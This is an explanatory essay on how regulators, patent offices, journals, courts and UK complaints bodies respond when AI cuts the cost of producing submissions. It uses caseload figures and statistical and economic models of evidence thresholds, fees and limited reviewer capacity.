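# How Review Institutions Respond When AI Makes Evidence Cheap to Produce

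## What reviewers do and why cheap evidence strains them

Many important decisions rest on material that an interested party has prepared. Drug companies run the trials of their own drugs, inventors describe their own inventions, researchers write up their own results, and litigants plead their own cases. A review institution is a body that decides on such submissions. Its evidence demand is what a submitter must supply before the institution will consider or approve a submission. Its reviewers try to find out whether the material is sound.

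Production effort is the time and other resources a submitter uses to produce a submission or a piece of evidence. Checking effort is the time and other resources reviewers need to find out whether the evidence holds up. Review capacity is the total qualified checking an institution can do in a given period, and it grows slowly because it depends mostly on trained people. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI systems that write text and code have steeply reduced production effort, while checking effort has fallen much less.

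### Four institutions

A drug regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, receives applications that can run to hundreds of thousands of pages, including laboratory and animal studies, manufacturing records and, most importantly, the results of trials in patients. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and other specialists read each application and decide whether the company may sell the drug for a stated use. A false approval (accepting a submission that deserved refusal) exposes patients to a drug that harms them or does nothing, while a wrongful refusal keeps a working treatment from people who need it. AI can now draft a trial's narrative report from its data tables in hours instead of weeks, but a statistician who suspects that the company mishandled the data on patients who dropped out still has to go back to the individual records.

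A single examiner usually reviews each patent application in a limited number of hours. The application describes an invention and lists numbered claims, each defining something the applicant wants the exclusive right to make or sell, generally for up to twenty years. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications for anything that already discloses what is claimed. If the examiner misses an earlier disclosure, the patent's owner can demand payment for something that was not new, until a competitor pays to challenge the patent. An applicant can use a chatbot to turn one claim into forty variants in about an hour, and the examiner must compare every variant with the earlier literature.

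Journals depend on labor they mostly do not pay for. An editor looks at a manuscript first and may refuse it at once (desk rejection). Otherwise, two or three outside researchers review it and advise the editor whether to publish. Mistakes here do less harm at first, but they spread as other scientists cite the false finding and build on it. Suppose a program analyzes a public health survey, finds that people who eat more of some nutrient are less likely to have some disease, and writes the paper in an afternoon. Checking whether the link is real can take a referee weeks. The referee has to ask how many other links the program tried and, ideally, look for external validation, which is confirmation of the finding in other data.

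Courts receive claims, evidence and legal argument, and a judge decides who wins. Because of an error, someone can lose a home, custody of a child, or their liberty. Unlike the other three institutions, courts have an opposing party with a reason to check the submission, which it does at its own expense. That help is weakest when both sides are self-represented litigants, meaning they have no lawyer. A chatbot can write a brief that cites a dozen precedents in about a minute, but somebody then has to look up each case to see whether it exists and whether it supports the argument.

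### Effort as a filter

These institutions never had the capacity to check everything people might send them. They coped partly because submitting things was hard. Someone with a claim worth £2,000 and a one-in-ten chance of winning can expect £200 from it on average, so the claim is not worth filing if a lawyer charges £500 to prepare the papers. If a chatbot prepares them for free, filing makes sense, even though the claim is no stronger. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, made the same point in a lecture in early 2026, saying that until now "claim numbers were limited by the availability and cost of lawyers" (quoted in Tomlinson and Meers, 2026, *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*).

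Reviewers could also learn from the effort put into the submissions they did receive. A complete, well-organized file suggested that its author had thought the matter through, and a reviewer could use that impression to decide where to look harder. Economists call this a costly signal, one that reveals quality because it is harder for weak submitters to produce than for strong ones. Etherington (2026), a lawyer advising professional regulators, argues in *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem* that AI has weakened the link between how a submission looks and what it demonstrates. Her sharpest example is the reflective statement, which a doctor or lawyer facing discipline often writes to show insight into what went wrong. Panels have treated these statements as evidence about the person, but a chatbot can write a persuasive one for someone who hasn't reflected at all.

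The old filter was crude, so its loss is not entirely bad. It stopped weak cases, but also strong ones from people who were poor, busy or bad at writing formal English. Some of the additional submissions are valid grievances that used to go unheard.

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 recent cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in demand for public services to AI. By their coding, 60% of the cases involved more requests, 90% involved more complex requests, and half involved both. In some of the German social court cases, letters ran past 4,000 pages. They argue that the worst-hit services had owed their resilience to "friction rather than design". The sample cannot show how common such surges are or how much of each one AI caused, because it includes only cases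 that somebody publicly blamed on AI, and officials notice odd prose more readily than a few hundred extra forms. Still, the many cases of greater complexity matter because a cap on the number of requests does not limit their length.

### Complaints to UK professional regulators

Britain's professional regulators license doctors, dentists, solicitors, barristers and others, and can bar them from practice. Anyone may submit a complaint to a regulator, and the first reviewer is a caseworker who decides whether it warrants an investigation. According to *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* (Atkinson, 2026), staff must sift even a spurious concern before they can dismiss it.

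The Bar Standards Board, which regulates nearly 18,500 barristers with 147 staff, has been the most explicit about AI. In its *Business Plan 2026/27*, it called AI "a contributing factor in driving reports" and admitted that it had not fully met its timeliness targets. A spokesperson told Legal IT Insider (*Bar Standards Board sees influx of AI-generated complaints against barristers*) that complaints written with AI can take longer to assess and were contributing to a rise of about 25% in annual volume. The board had been less sure a few months earlier, when its minutes from late 2025 recorded "no obvious cause" for the increase in reports and mentioned AI only as a possible reason for the change in their complexity. Staff were still missing their targets even though, according to the same minutes, they had cleared 571 reports in a quarter, the most ever.

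In the financial year that began in November 2024, reports to the Solicitors Regulation Authority rose by 27% while its assessment team raised its monthly output by 15%, according to Legal Futures' *SRA under pressure as reports about solicitors spiral upwards*. The share of initial assessments finished within two months fell to 36%, against a target of 80%. A fairly small gap between growth in submissions and growth in capacity is enough to cause such delays, because unfinished cases pile up from month to month.

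Nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to AI. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly caseloads from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analyzed the role of AI, and he calls the evidence circumstantial. In *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026), the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, lists possible explanations that include greater public awareness and pressure on health services, but does not mention AI. The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports that the ombudsman estimated, from a small early sample, that AI had contributed to up to 35% of the responses it receives to its initial assessments. AI made some of those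 responses clearer, but others took caseworkers a disproportionate amount of time to verify. Lipson, in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, reports the ombudsman's warning that complaints citing invented laws and rulings were causing delays.

The General Medical Council made 13,465 initial decisions on concerns about doctors in 2025, up from 10,769 in 2024. Members of the public accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase, while concerns from employers, police and others acting in an official role stayed flat. This could be because complaining became easier for laypeople in particular, but greater public awareness would produce the same pattern. Of the roughly 2,700 additional decisions, about 2,600 ended in closure and 91 in a formal investigation. That is about one investigation for every 30 additional concerns, compared with one for every 12 concerns in 2024.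 This suggests that the additional complaints were weaker on average, though some still looked serious enough to investigate.

Disciplinary outcomes are less informative. Dentistry's *GDC fitness to practise concerns rise 26%* (2026) reports that the dental regulator struck off 18 professionals in 2025, the same number as the year before, despite the rise in concerns. Disciplinary cases often last more than a year, so many of those 18 probably began with complaints made before the surge.

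The solicitors' figures are harder to interpret, and more worrying. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, in *New data reveals significant rise in reports and investigations* (2026), counted 8,955 reports in the six months to April 2026, 27% more than in the same months a year earlier. Yet the number its assessors passed on for investigation fell by 11%, from 1,479 to 1,322. The new reports may have been weak and the older batch unusually strong, or assessors under pressure may have let good complaints go or applied a stricter test. The published counts are compatible with all of these explanations. The Bar Standards Board maintains that the quality of its decisions has stayed high and only speed has suffered, but that is its own assessment.

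### What an institution can do

Institutions have five main ways to respond, and they can combine them.

Reviewers can ask for more of the same evidence: another experiment, a longer form, a fuller statement of the case. This is the most familiar response, and AI undermines it most directly, because someone who used AI to produce the first ten pages easily can usually produce the next ten just as easily. A second clinical trial is an exception because it needs patients, whom AI cannot supply.

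Reviewers can ask for a different kind of evidence, one that is harder to fake or easier to check. Evidence often has only one of these properties. Etherington recommends that regulators rely more on documents from the time of the events and on talking to people directly. An interview is hard to fake, but it takes an hour of the reviewer's time. A formal proof is a mathematical proof written so that a computer program can check every step. Verifying it takes the reviewer almost no effort, though someone must still confirm that the theorem matches its author's claim.

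Review institutions can limit submissions or charge for them. A cap restricts how many submissions one person may make in a period, and a fee or an entry threshold can also reduce the number. The pharmacy regulator, whose annual concerns had doubled in five years, drafted criteria under which only "serious" or repeated incidents would be likely to lead to proceedings, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC reveals draft criteria to cut record number of fitness-to-practise concerns* (2025). The Financial Ombudsman Service now charges professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026) reports that complaints fell to 47,300 in the last quarter of 2025, from 68,400 a year earlier, and that the ombudsman found those from representatives "better evidenced". The fee doesn't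 explain the whole fall, because a pause in the handling of car finance complaints also cut the numbers, according to FStech's *Complaints to Financial Ombudsman fall to lowest level in two years*. This fee falls on firms that file in bulk, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that barriers such as a fee on everyone deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

Reviewers can punish carelessness, as when a judge fines a lawyer for citing a case that does not exist. This gives submitters a reason to check before filing, so they take on some of the checking work in place of the work they once did to produce the evidence. But a penalty deters only if someone is likely to catch the error, so reviewers still have to check. Some institutions also have little room to penalize such errors. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information law in the UK, advises public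 authorities that a request can be valid even if it refers to case law that does not exist.

Reviewers can also use AI to check evidence. Taddia (2026), in *SRA Eyes Legal AI Tools To Tackle Surge In Complaints*, reports that the solicitors' regulator was exploring the commercial tools Legora and Harvey for this purpose. In Schmitz and colleagues' dataset of 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools in 21 and added friction, such as fees or access limits, in 14. Most of the tools handled a single step, such as sorting public comments. AI is the only response that could reduce the work of checking generally, provided that people do not have to redo what it does.

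Institutions can also do the opposite and ask for less. Atkinson suggests a word limit on the first complaint, after which the assessor requests any further evidence the case needs. This lets the reviewer, rather than the submitter, decide how much there is to read. An institution could also drop requirements that are no longer informative, such as the reflective statement, which anyone can now generate. But a short form may leave out details that would have shown that a case was serious or a claim was false.

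### The question

Requiring more evidence can improve decisions by deterring weak submissions or exposing them, but it can also make decisions worse because reviewers must read more material in the same number of hours.

An invented example shows how the two effects trade off. An institution has 10,000 hours of review capacity a year and receives 1,000 submissions, each of which takes 10 hours to check. It then adds a requirement that takes two more hours to read per submission. To stay within capacity, it needs about 167 submitters, or one in six, to give up. That may well happen if the new item is hard to produce. If AI produces it with no effort, nobody gives up, the workload rises to 12,000 hours, and the institution must either let a backlog grow or do 12 hours' worth of checking in 10. But if the new item also makes four hours of the old checking unnecessary, the workload drops to 8,000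 hours even if nobody gives up.

Even in an overloaded office, two hours spent on very informative evidence may be worth more than five spent on the old kind. It also matters who the 167 are. The requirement has worked if they had weak cases, but if they had sound cases and no money, the institution has in effect wrongly refused them, without those errors ever appearing in its statistics.

When the effort needed to produce evidence has fallen much further than the effort needed to check it, under what conditions does demanding more evidence prevent more false approvals and wrongful refusals than it causes by using up review capacity?

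## Statistical models: how strict a standard should be when evidence is cheap

Statisticians and economists have a precise answer for the simplest case, in which the institution chooses only how strong the statistical evidence must be. In their standard example, a drug company pays for a trial, and the regulator approves the drug if the result meets a threshold announced beforehand. The best threshold depends on how much the trial costs.

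### The approval game

Even a drug that does nothing will sometimes look good in a trial, because the patients who took it happened to recover faster. The p-value is the probability that a useless drug would do at least as well as the tested drug did. If the regulator approves a drug whenever its p-value is at most a threshold, α, then a useless drug is approved with probability α. At α = 0.05, one in twenty useless drugs is approved, and a lower α makes the standard stricter.

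Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, model approval as a game. The regulator moves first and announces the standard. The company, which knows whether its drug works, then decides whether to pay C for a trial. It earns R if the regulator approves the drug and nothing if the regulator refuses. A company with a useless drug wins R with probability α and pays C either way, so its expected profit is

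αR − C

and it stays away only if α ≤ C/R. The regulator doesn't have to recognize useless drugs under this rule. It only has to make the gamble a bad one for companies that know their drugs are useless.

In their example, a trial costs $10 million and α is 0.05. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million, so it does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If useless drugs outnumber working ones twenty to one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless, even though the test is as strict as before. Lowering α to 0.005 turns the expected gain back into a $5 million loss.

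The economist Aleksey Tetenov had derived the C/R rule earlier. His *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) showed that it screens out every company with a bad product. An earlier version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), argues against going stricter. Once α is down to C/R, nobody with a bad product applies, so lowering it further only makes good products fail more often. A regulator who believes that good proposals are common should set α somewhat above C/R, accepting a few bad proposals in exchange for passing more good ones. But Tetenov thinks the supply of bad proposals is close to unlimited, since anyone could think up thousands of worthless education reforms, and the more bad proposals there are, the closer the best threshold gets to C/R.

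The threshold varies widely among real drugs. In the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), Tetenov divides an average late-stage trial cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of $802 million to get a threshold of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth sell about 5.5 times as much, which lowers their threshold to 2.7%. On these figures, giving a useless drug a 5% chance of passing is stricter than necessary if the drug would earn an average profit, but too generous if it could be a bestseller.

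The same rule applies without p-values if α is the chance that a worthless submission passes review. It then covers a patent application, or a small legal claim that becomes worth filing once a chatbot replaces the lawyer.

### When the trial gets cheaper

The table applies the rule to a $200 million trial, and then to the same trial after a tenfold fall in cost.

| Trial cost (C) | Revenue if approved (R) | Highest α that deters (C/R) | Expected profit from a useless drug at α = 0.05 |
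|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $1 billion | 0.2 | −$150 million |
| $200 million | $10 billion | 0.02 | +$300 million |
| $20 million | $1 billion | 0.02 | +$30 million |
| $20 million | $10 billion | 0.002 | +$480 million |

A threshold of 0.05 kept useless drugs out of the $1 billion market at the old cost, but at the new cost it doesn't keep them out of either market. The threshold has to fall in proportion to the cost, because under any fixed α, seeking approval for a useless drug becomes profitable on average once C drops below αR. When C reaches zero, the only threshold that deters everyone is zero, and at that threshold the regulator approves nothing.

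How far C falls depends on the type of evidence. A drug trial still needs patients, and vaccine trials cost roughly $50,000 per participant. A rule requiring at least 1,000 participants therefore keeps C above $50 million, however cheaply the company writes its protocol and report. Analyses of existing data have no such minimum cost. If a published paper is worth $2,000 to its author's career and the analysis costs $200, any α up to 0.1 deters an author who knows there is nothing to find. If a program does the analysis for $2, α has to be 0.001 or lower to deter the same author.

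Tetenov notes that when a deterrent works, the regulator does not see the proposals it deters. A journal therefore cannot easily predict from its past submissions how many worthless papers people would write if writing them took no effort.

A fee could replace the lost cost. In the $1 billion market, with trials at $20 million and α at 0.05, a $30 million fee would bring the bluffer's expected profit back to zero. Tetenov considers an extreme case in which companies know for certain whether their products work, and good products earn more than bad ones. The regulator could then ignore the data and require each applicant to spend exactly what a product with no effect would earn, because only companies with good products would pay. This fails if applicants are unsure of their products' quality or can't afford the required spending.

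### Many attempts

When evidence is easy to produce, people can also run many tests. At α = 0.05, someone who tests 20 useless products has a 64% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 100 products, the chance is 99%.

Repeated attempts pose the same problem as a single attempt if each one costs C. As Tetenov points out, a gamble that loses money once also loses money when repeated. At α = 0.05, a false success takes 20 attempts on average, which cost 20C. Persistence is therefore profitable only if R is more than 20C, the same condition as for a single attempt.

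A company that runs many tests should face a stricter standard for each one if later tests cost less than the first. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) considers a company that uses one study to test several treatments, or one treatment in several groups of patients. Suppose it runs J tests, each worth b if it succeeds, and a useless treatment passes each test with probability α. If none of the treatments work, the company still earns Jαb on average, so to make such a study unprofitable, α must be no higher than the study's total cost divided by Jb. If total cost rises in proportion to J, α need not change. If extra tests are free, α must be divided by J, which is the Bonferroni correction that many statisticians apply regardless of cost.

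Drug trials fall in between. Using published cost data, Viviano and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 5% for one test should become 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three, and level off at 1.4% as the company adds more tests. Under a conventional correction, the threshold would be 2.5% for two tests and 1.7% for three, and would keep falling toward zero. In a second dataset, of experiments on anti-poverty programs, cost rose only weakly with the number of treatments, and the right adjustment was close to the conventional one.

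A program that searches a public dataset is at the far end of this range, because even its thousandth test costs only about as much as the electricity to run it. The full correction should apply here, which for 100 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005. But reviewers can apply it only if they know how many tests were run. Viviano and colleagues assume that researchers declare their tests in advance, as US law requires for many clinical trials. A researcher analyzing a survey can run 100 tests, report one, and have the journal judge it against 0.05. In that case, a record of what the researcher tried would help the reviewer more than a lower threshold.

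### What a stricter standard costs

If an institution lowers its significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, useless products pass a tenth as often. Working products also pass less often unless their makers collect more data.

A trial's power is the chance that a working product passes it, and statisticians usually plan for 80%. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, gives the usual target: for 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.05, the effect that planners hope to detect should be 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the trial's estimate. For a threshold of 0.005, the multiple rises to about 3.65. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, the trial needs (3.65/2.80)² ≈ 1.7 times as many patients. That is a modest increase for a tenfold cut in false successes, provided that more patients exist and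 somebody can pay for them. If the sample cannot grow, as in a survey that has already finished, the stricter threshold lowers power from 80% to about 50%.

A stricter threshold does the most harm to products with small markets. Suppose an effective drug for a rare disease would earn $300 million if approved, and its trial costs $200 million. At 80% power, the company expects $240 million in revenue, so it runs the trial. Under the stricter threshold, the same trial has 50% power and an expected revenue of $150 million, which is less than it costs. Restoring 80% power would require a trial about 70% larger, which might cost $340 million, more than the drug could earn. The company never applies, so the regulator has no record of a refusal.

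If the original trial cost $20 million, however, the larger one would cost only $34 million, which the drug would easily earn back. A stricter standard therefore does little damage when evidence has become cheaper for everyone. It does more damage when an institution adopts it because some submitters can now produce evidence cheaply, while others, perhaps with rarer patients or less access to AI, still pay as much as before.

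Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, examine this tradeoff with companies that choose how many patients to enroll. A company that knows its product is worse than existing treatments enrolls as few as the rules allow, because more data would make approval less likely. The paper identifies a critical threshold at which a company whose product is exactly as good as existing treatments breaks even. Below it, no inferior product enters, so lowering the threshold further prevents no false approvals and keeps out more good products. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, whatever weight the regulator gives to the two kinds of error.

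For cancer drugs earning about $5 billion, they put the critical threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, and they find that 0.05 fits drugs with roughly median revenue. This is weak support for the conventional 0.05, since their estimates of a cancer drug's fixed costs range from $150 million to $1 billion. Their warning about the institution's own statistics is more useful. Loosening a standard can raise the failure rate among good products that apply, because it attracts products that are only slightly better than existing ones and often fail. A regulator that looked only at its files would conclude that it had become worse at recognizing good products, even though it was missing fewer of them.

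The standard can vary between companies. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the regulator offers a menu of thresholds, each with its own trial cost and reward, and each company chooses one based on what it privately knows about its product.

### Three ways to approve a drug

Bates and colleagues apply their model to three simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) practice. Drug regulators normally use two-sided p-values, which count surprising results in either direction, so a useless drug has a 0.025 chance of passing one trial at the 0.05 level. The table's third column assumes that each trial has 80% power at that level. The last two columns show how much profit an approval must bring before a company gains by testing a drug it knows is useless. The first of these uses their assumed total trial cost of $50 million, and the second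 uses $5 million.

| Approval rule | Useless drug passes | Working drug passes | Bluffing pays above ($50 million) | Bluffing pays above ($5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials at 0.05 | 0.06% | 64% | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| One trial at 0.01 | 0.5% | 59% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Either of two trials at 0.05 | 4.9% | 96% | $1 billion | $100 million |

Requiring two successful trials strongly deters companies from testing drugs they know are useless, because the small chances of passing each trial multiply. Testing such a drug is unprofitable unless it would be one of the biggest sellers in history, and even a tenfold fall in trial costs would leave most useless drugs not worth testing. The single-trial rule deters companies by a much smaller margin, which matters now that the FDA has moved toward requiring one trial instead of two. Accepting a success in either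 of two trials is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but Bates and colleagues cite the agency's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not.

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that these figures leave out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, and insurers who refuse to pay much for a doubtful drug, all of which would reduce the temptation. But companies seldom know that a drug is useless. More often they have a candidate that will probably fail but might be a bestseller, which makes the temptation stronger than the figures suggest.

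*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) derives a ceiling on the share of approved drugs that are useless, based on the idea that a company pays for a trial only if it gives its drug at least some chance. The paper tightens a simpler ceiling from earlier work, αR/C, where α is the significance threshold, R is the revenue from an approved drug and C is the cost of the trial. At α = C/R, the simpler ceiling is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee that at most a tenth of approvals are false, α has to be a tenth of C/R. For a $200 million trial and a drug worth $10 billion, that means 0.002 instead of 0.02. If C falls tenfold and α stays the same, the ceiling rises tenfold.

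Shi and colleagues also allow for risk aversion, since many companies would refuse a gamble with a small positive expected profit. They assume that trials cost $200 million and that an approved drug that doesn't work earns at most $800 million. If a working drug earns $25 billion and companies are indifferent to risk, the ceiling on false approvals is 7% when two trials must both succeed, 39% when one trial must succeed at the 0.01 level, and 89% when success in either of two trials is enough. Strong risk aversion lowers these ceilings to 3.5%, 23% and 78%.

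A 1% chance of $25 billion is worth $250 million, enough to justify the trial. This explains the 89%, even though a company certain that its drug was useless would stay away under all three rules. In a similar, earlier example by Tetenov, a company that gives its product a 90% chance of being harmful still tests it, because profits rise so steeply if the product turns out to be good. Risk aversion makes such gambles less attractive, but it cannot protect an institution when trying costs nothing, because the company then has nothing to lose.

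### Betting scores

A regulator has to know R to use the C/R rule, but companies have an incentive to understate it. Bates and colleagues propose replacing the p-value with a betting score, which statisticians call an e-value. The regulator computes this score, which is never negative, from the trial data using a formula fixed in advance. The formula must give an average score of at most 1 when the drug is useless. The company pays C for the trial and receives a license to earn at most C times its score.

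For example, a formula might give a score of 20 when the p-value is at most 0.05 and 0 otherwise. A useless drug scores 20 one time in twenty, so its average score is 1. If a trial costs $200 million, success brings a license to earn up to $4 billion, and a company with a useless drug can expect at best to get its $200 million back. If the trial costs $20 million, the license caps earnings at $400 million. The regulator does not have to revise the threshold because the reward shrinks with the cost. Bates and colleagues prove that every scheme of this kind that deters useless products must use such scores. They also show that a company free to choose its own formula would pick one equivalent to a threshold of C/R, so the regulator gets the right standard without learning R.

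When trials are cheap, a company needs a very high score to earn a large license. A working drug can reach such a score more easily than this suggests, because its score compounds as patients join the trial. In one illustration, the drug improves outcomes by a fifth of a standard deviation and the score typically grows by about 2% per patient. At that rate, making up for a tenfold fall in the trial's cost, C, takes about 115 more patients.

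Companies also look at results as they come in, and may stop a trial as soon as the results look good. With an ordinary p-value, every extra look is another chance for a false success. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend betting scores to such trials. They require a useless drug's average score to be at most 1 whenever the company chooses to stop, and show that this removes any expected profit from choosing when to stop.

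They also describe milestone payments, which a company receives as its evidence accumulates. The chance that a useless drug's score ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. If C is $200 million, a regulator could let the company earn $1 billion in a limited market once the score reaches 10, and another $4 billion once it reaches 40. For a useless drug, each payment is worth at most $100 million on average, so the two together are worth no more than C. In this model the company pays C once at the start and can then collect data for as long as it likes, so cheap additional data does not weaken the deterrent. The company must pay C again for each new product.

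The FDA would need new powers to use any of this, because it doesn't cap drug companies' profits. It would also need to know C, the cost of a trial, and AI makes that harder. If the FDA still believes a trial costs $200 million when the company has found a way to run it for $20 million, a useless drug can return as much as $200 million on average for the $20 million spent.

### Honest data and free checking

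All these models assume the data are genuine. Tetenov restricts his analysis to credible data, and Hossain and colleagues assume that legal and reputational risks deter companies from falsifying results. This assumption is reasonable for a large drug trial involving many hospitals, but much less so for a spreadsheet attached to a manuscript.

Someone who invents data can invent a p-value of 0.0001 as easily as one of 0.04, so lowering α does not stop them. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection, d, and the penalty, P. Fabrication is unprofitable only if (1 − d)R ≤ C + dP. When C is close to zero and the penalty equals the reward, R, reviewers have to catch at least half of all fabrications. They can do that only by examining the underlying records, which takes far longer than reading a p-value.

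The models also ignore the work of reviewing. In them, a useless submission does harm only if it is approved, and a strict enough threshold makes that rare. Suppose 1,000 people each submit a useless finding to an institution that has set α at 0.001. On average, the institution will approve only one, but reviewers will still have to check all 1,000, which delays sound submissions.

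## Economic models of a limited pool of reviewers

The approval models in the last section assume that checking takes no time or effort. Other economists assume that reviewer hours are limited and study what happens to them when submissions become easy to write. Nearly all of them study journals, but much of their reasoning applies wherever submitters know more about the quality of their material than reviewers do.

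### Signals that AI can copy

The idea of a costly signal comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Suppose employers pay $20,000 extra to anyone with a certain certificate, and earning it takes a strong worker $10,000 worth of effort but a weak worker $30,000 worth. Only strong workers will earn it, so employers can use it to identify them, even if the course taught them nothing. If a new tool cuts the effort by 90% for both groups, everyone earns the certificate and employers learn nothing from it. Employers could distinguish strong workers again by requiring ten certificates for the extra $20,000.

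Journals rely on similar signals. In his 2002 theory of publication standards, Glenn Ellison distinguishes the importance of a paper's main idea from its craftsmanship, such as clear exposition, extensions and robustness checks. He shows how referees can come to put more and more weight on craftsmanship, much of which is now easy to produce with AI.

The clearest measurements of a signal losing its value come from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for one-off coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They scored how closely each application was tailored to the job posting, and used click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before AI writing tools spread, an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good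 reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to finish the job. Afterward, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applications convey nothing about ability. The simulated employers, who can judge workers only by their bids and public profiles, hire the ablest fifth 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Profiles on this site explained about 3% of the variation in ability. Real employers can look for other evidence. Cui and colleagues, cited in *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), found that employers on the same site began giving more weight to work histories.

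Cetemen and Ozdenoren's own model gives more reason to hope that employers can distinguish strong workers from weak ones. Workers can do the work themselves or buy AI output that looks identical, and employers see only the total. In one equilibrium, employers can still rank every worker correctly by how much each submits. Workers of middling ability add AI output to their own work, which raises the amount that the best workers must submit to stand out. The best workers buy no AI output and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than they did before it was available. When the work has no value except as a signal, as with a student's problem set, access to AI benefits nobody and leaves many workers worse off.

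This result is fragile, because the model has other equilibria in which employers can't tell the weakest workers apart. If workers can also sell their output elsewhere and AI is abundant, the amount a worker submits no longer depends on effort. A more important problem for review institutions is that the volume of submitted work in the model grows without limit as AI gets cheaper. This doesn't hurt employers in the model, because reading the work takes them no time or effort.

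### When someone has to check the signal

Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, adds the time reviewers spend reading. In his model, each researcher knows how promising their project is, which he calls their type, but the editor does not. The researcher chooses the paper's scope, or how much it sets out to show. Scope takes effort to produce, but the editor can see it immediately. The editor announces in advance how thoroughly reviewers will examine papers of a given scope, which Achim calls review depth. The reviewer time this takes is the verification load. In his worked version, it is roughly scope multiplied by depth, so a paper with twice the scope takes about twice as long to review equally thoroughly.

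Thorough review is also a reward here, because researchers want independent confirmation of their findings. Strong researchers value it more, because their findings are more likely to pass.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the thorough review reserved for broad papers is worth $6,000 to a strong researcher and $4,000 to a weak one. If each experiment costs $1,000 to run and write up, an editor who demands five extra experiments deters only the weak researcher. If the cost falls to $100, five experiments deter neither researcher, and the editor has to demand fifty to deter the weak one. At $10, the editor has to demand 500. If a reviewer needs an hour to check each experiment, the extra load per paper has risen from 5 hours to 500, and the editor has learned no more about the author than before.

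Achim proves the general version, that for any reviewer budget, production can become so easy that preserving a fixed difference in reward between broad and narrow papers would take more reviewing than the budget allows. The proof is by contradiction. A limited budget keeps scope limited, but the effort needed to produce work of limited scope shrinks toward zero, and eventually becomes too small to deter someone with a fixed amount to gain. The argument assumes that checking time keeps growing as work gets broader. It would fail where a reviewer could judge 500 experiments by auditing five at random.

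Long before reviewer hours run out, the editor does better to give up part of the distinction between researchers. The editor can have broad papers reviewed less thoroughly, so that weak researchers have less reason to imitate them, and narrow papers reviewed more thoroughly, so that weak researchers are content to submit those. Both changes put reviewer hours into the wrong papers. Alternatively, the editor can treat everyone alike. Achim assumes that the editor finds the best combination of these responses. Even so, past a certain point, making papers easier to produce never increases the knowledge that a given number of reviewer hours can establish, and may reduce it.

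Reviewers can make the loss larger. They are volunteers in this model, and they offer fewer hours when each hour is likely to contribute less. Suppose 10% more reviewer time would establish about 5% more knowledge. Under one standard assumption about the cost of reviewers' time, this drop in hours then turns an initial loss of 3% into a loss of 4%.

The number of researchers is fixed and each submits one paper, so the losses come entirely from scope becoming a weaker signal. In his main theorem, Achim proves only that verified knowledge stops rising, which allows for a plateau. To prove that it keeps declining, he adds a condition, roughly that reviewers save the most time by examining strong researchers' work more broadly and less deeply. Without this condition, the editor may end up treating everyone alike, after which making papers easier to produce does no more harm. Total welfare could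 even rise, since researchers use fewer resources to produce papers.

The result reverses if the editor can observe quality. Researchers then can't gain by imitating stronger ones, so the editor doesn't need to demand scope as proof and can choose whatever takes the least reviewer time. Easier production only helps researchers take part, and both verified knowledge and reviewer time rise or hold steady.

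This suggests three remedies. One is to give the editor information about quality before review starts that authors cannot manipulate. This brings the editor closer to the case of observable quality, and Achim shows that past the threshold such information becomes more valuable as production gets cheaper. Another is better tools for checking code, calculations or proofs, which reduce the hours needed to review a paper of any given scope. Finally, a fee that rises with scope can replace the lost production cost. In the example above, charging $5,000 for the thorough review of a broad paper would deter the weak researcher but not the strong one, and nobody would have to check fifty experiments. A flat fee, which most journals that charge for submissions use, would not do this because it adds the same amount to the price of a broad paper and a narrow one.

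Finally, researchers could pay for the reviewer time they use. Private information would then stop distorting the allocation, because each researcher would bear the full cost of the review they asked for. Achim notes that, in practice, paying reviewers by the hour or by the report does not reward careful work.

An institution that responds to easily produced submissions by asking for longer ones is doing what Achim's editor does, and it can expect the same growth in reviewer hours. None of Achim's remedies involves asking for more of what AI has made easy to produce.

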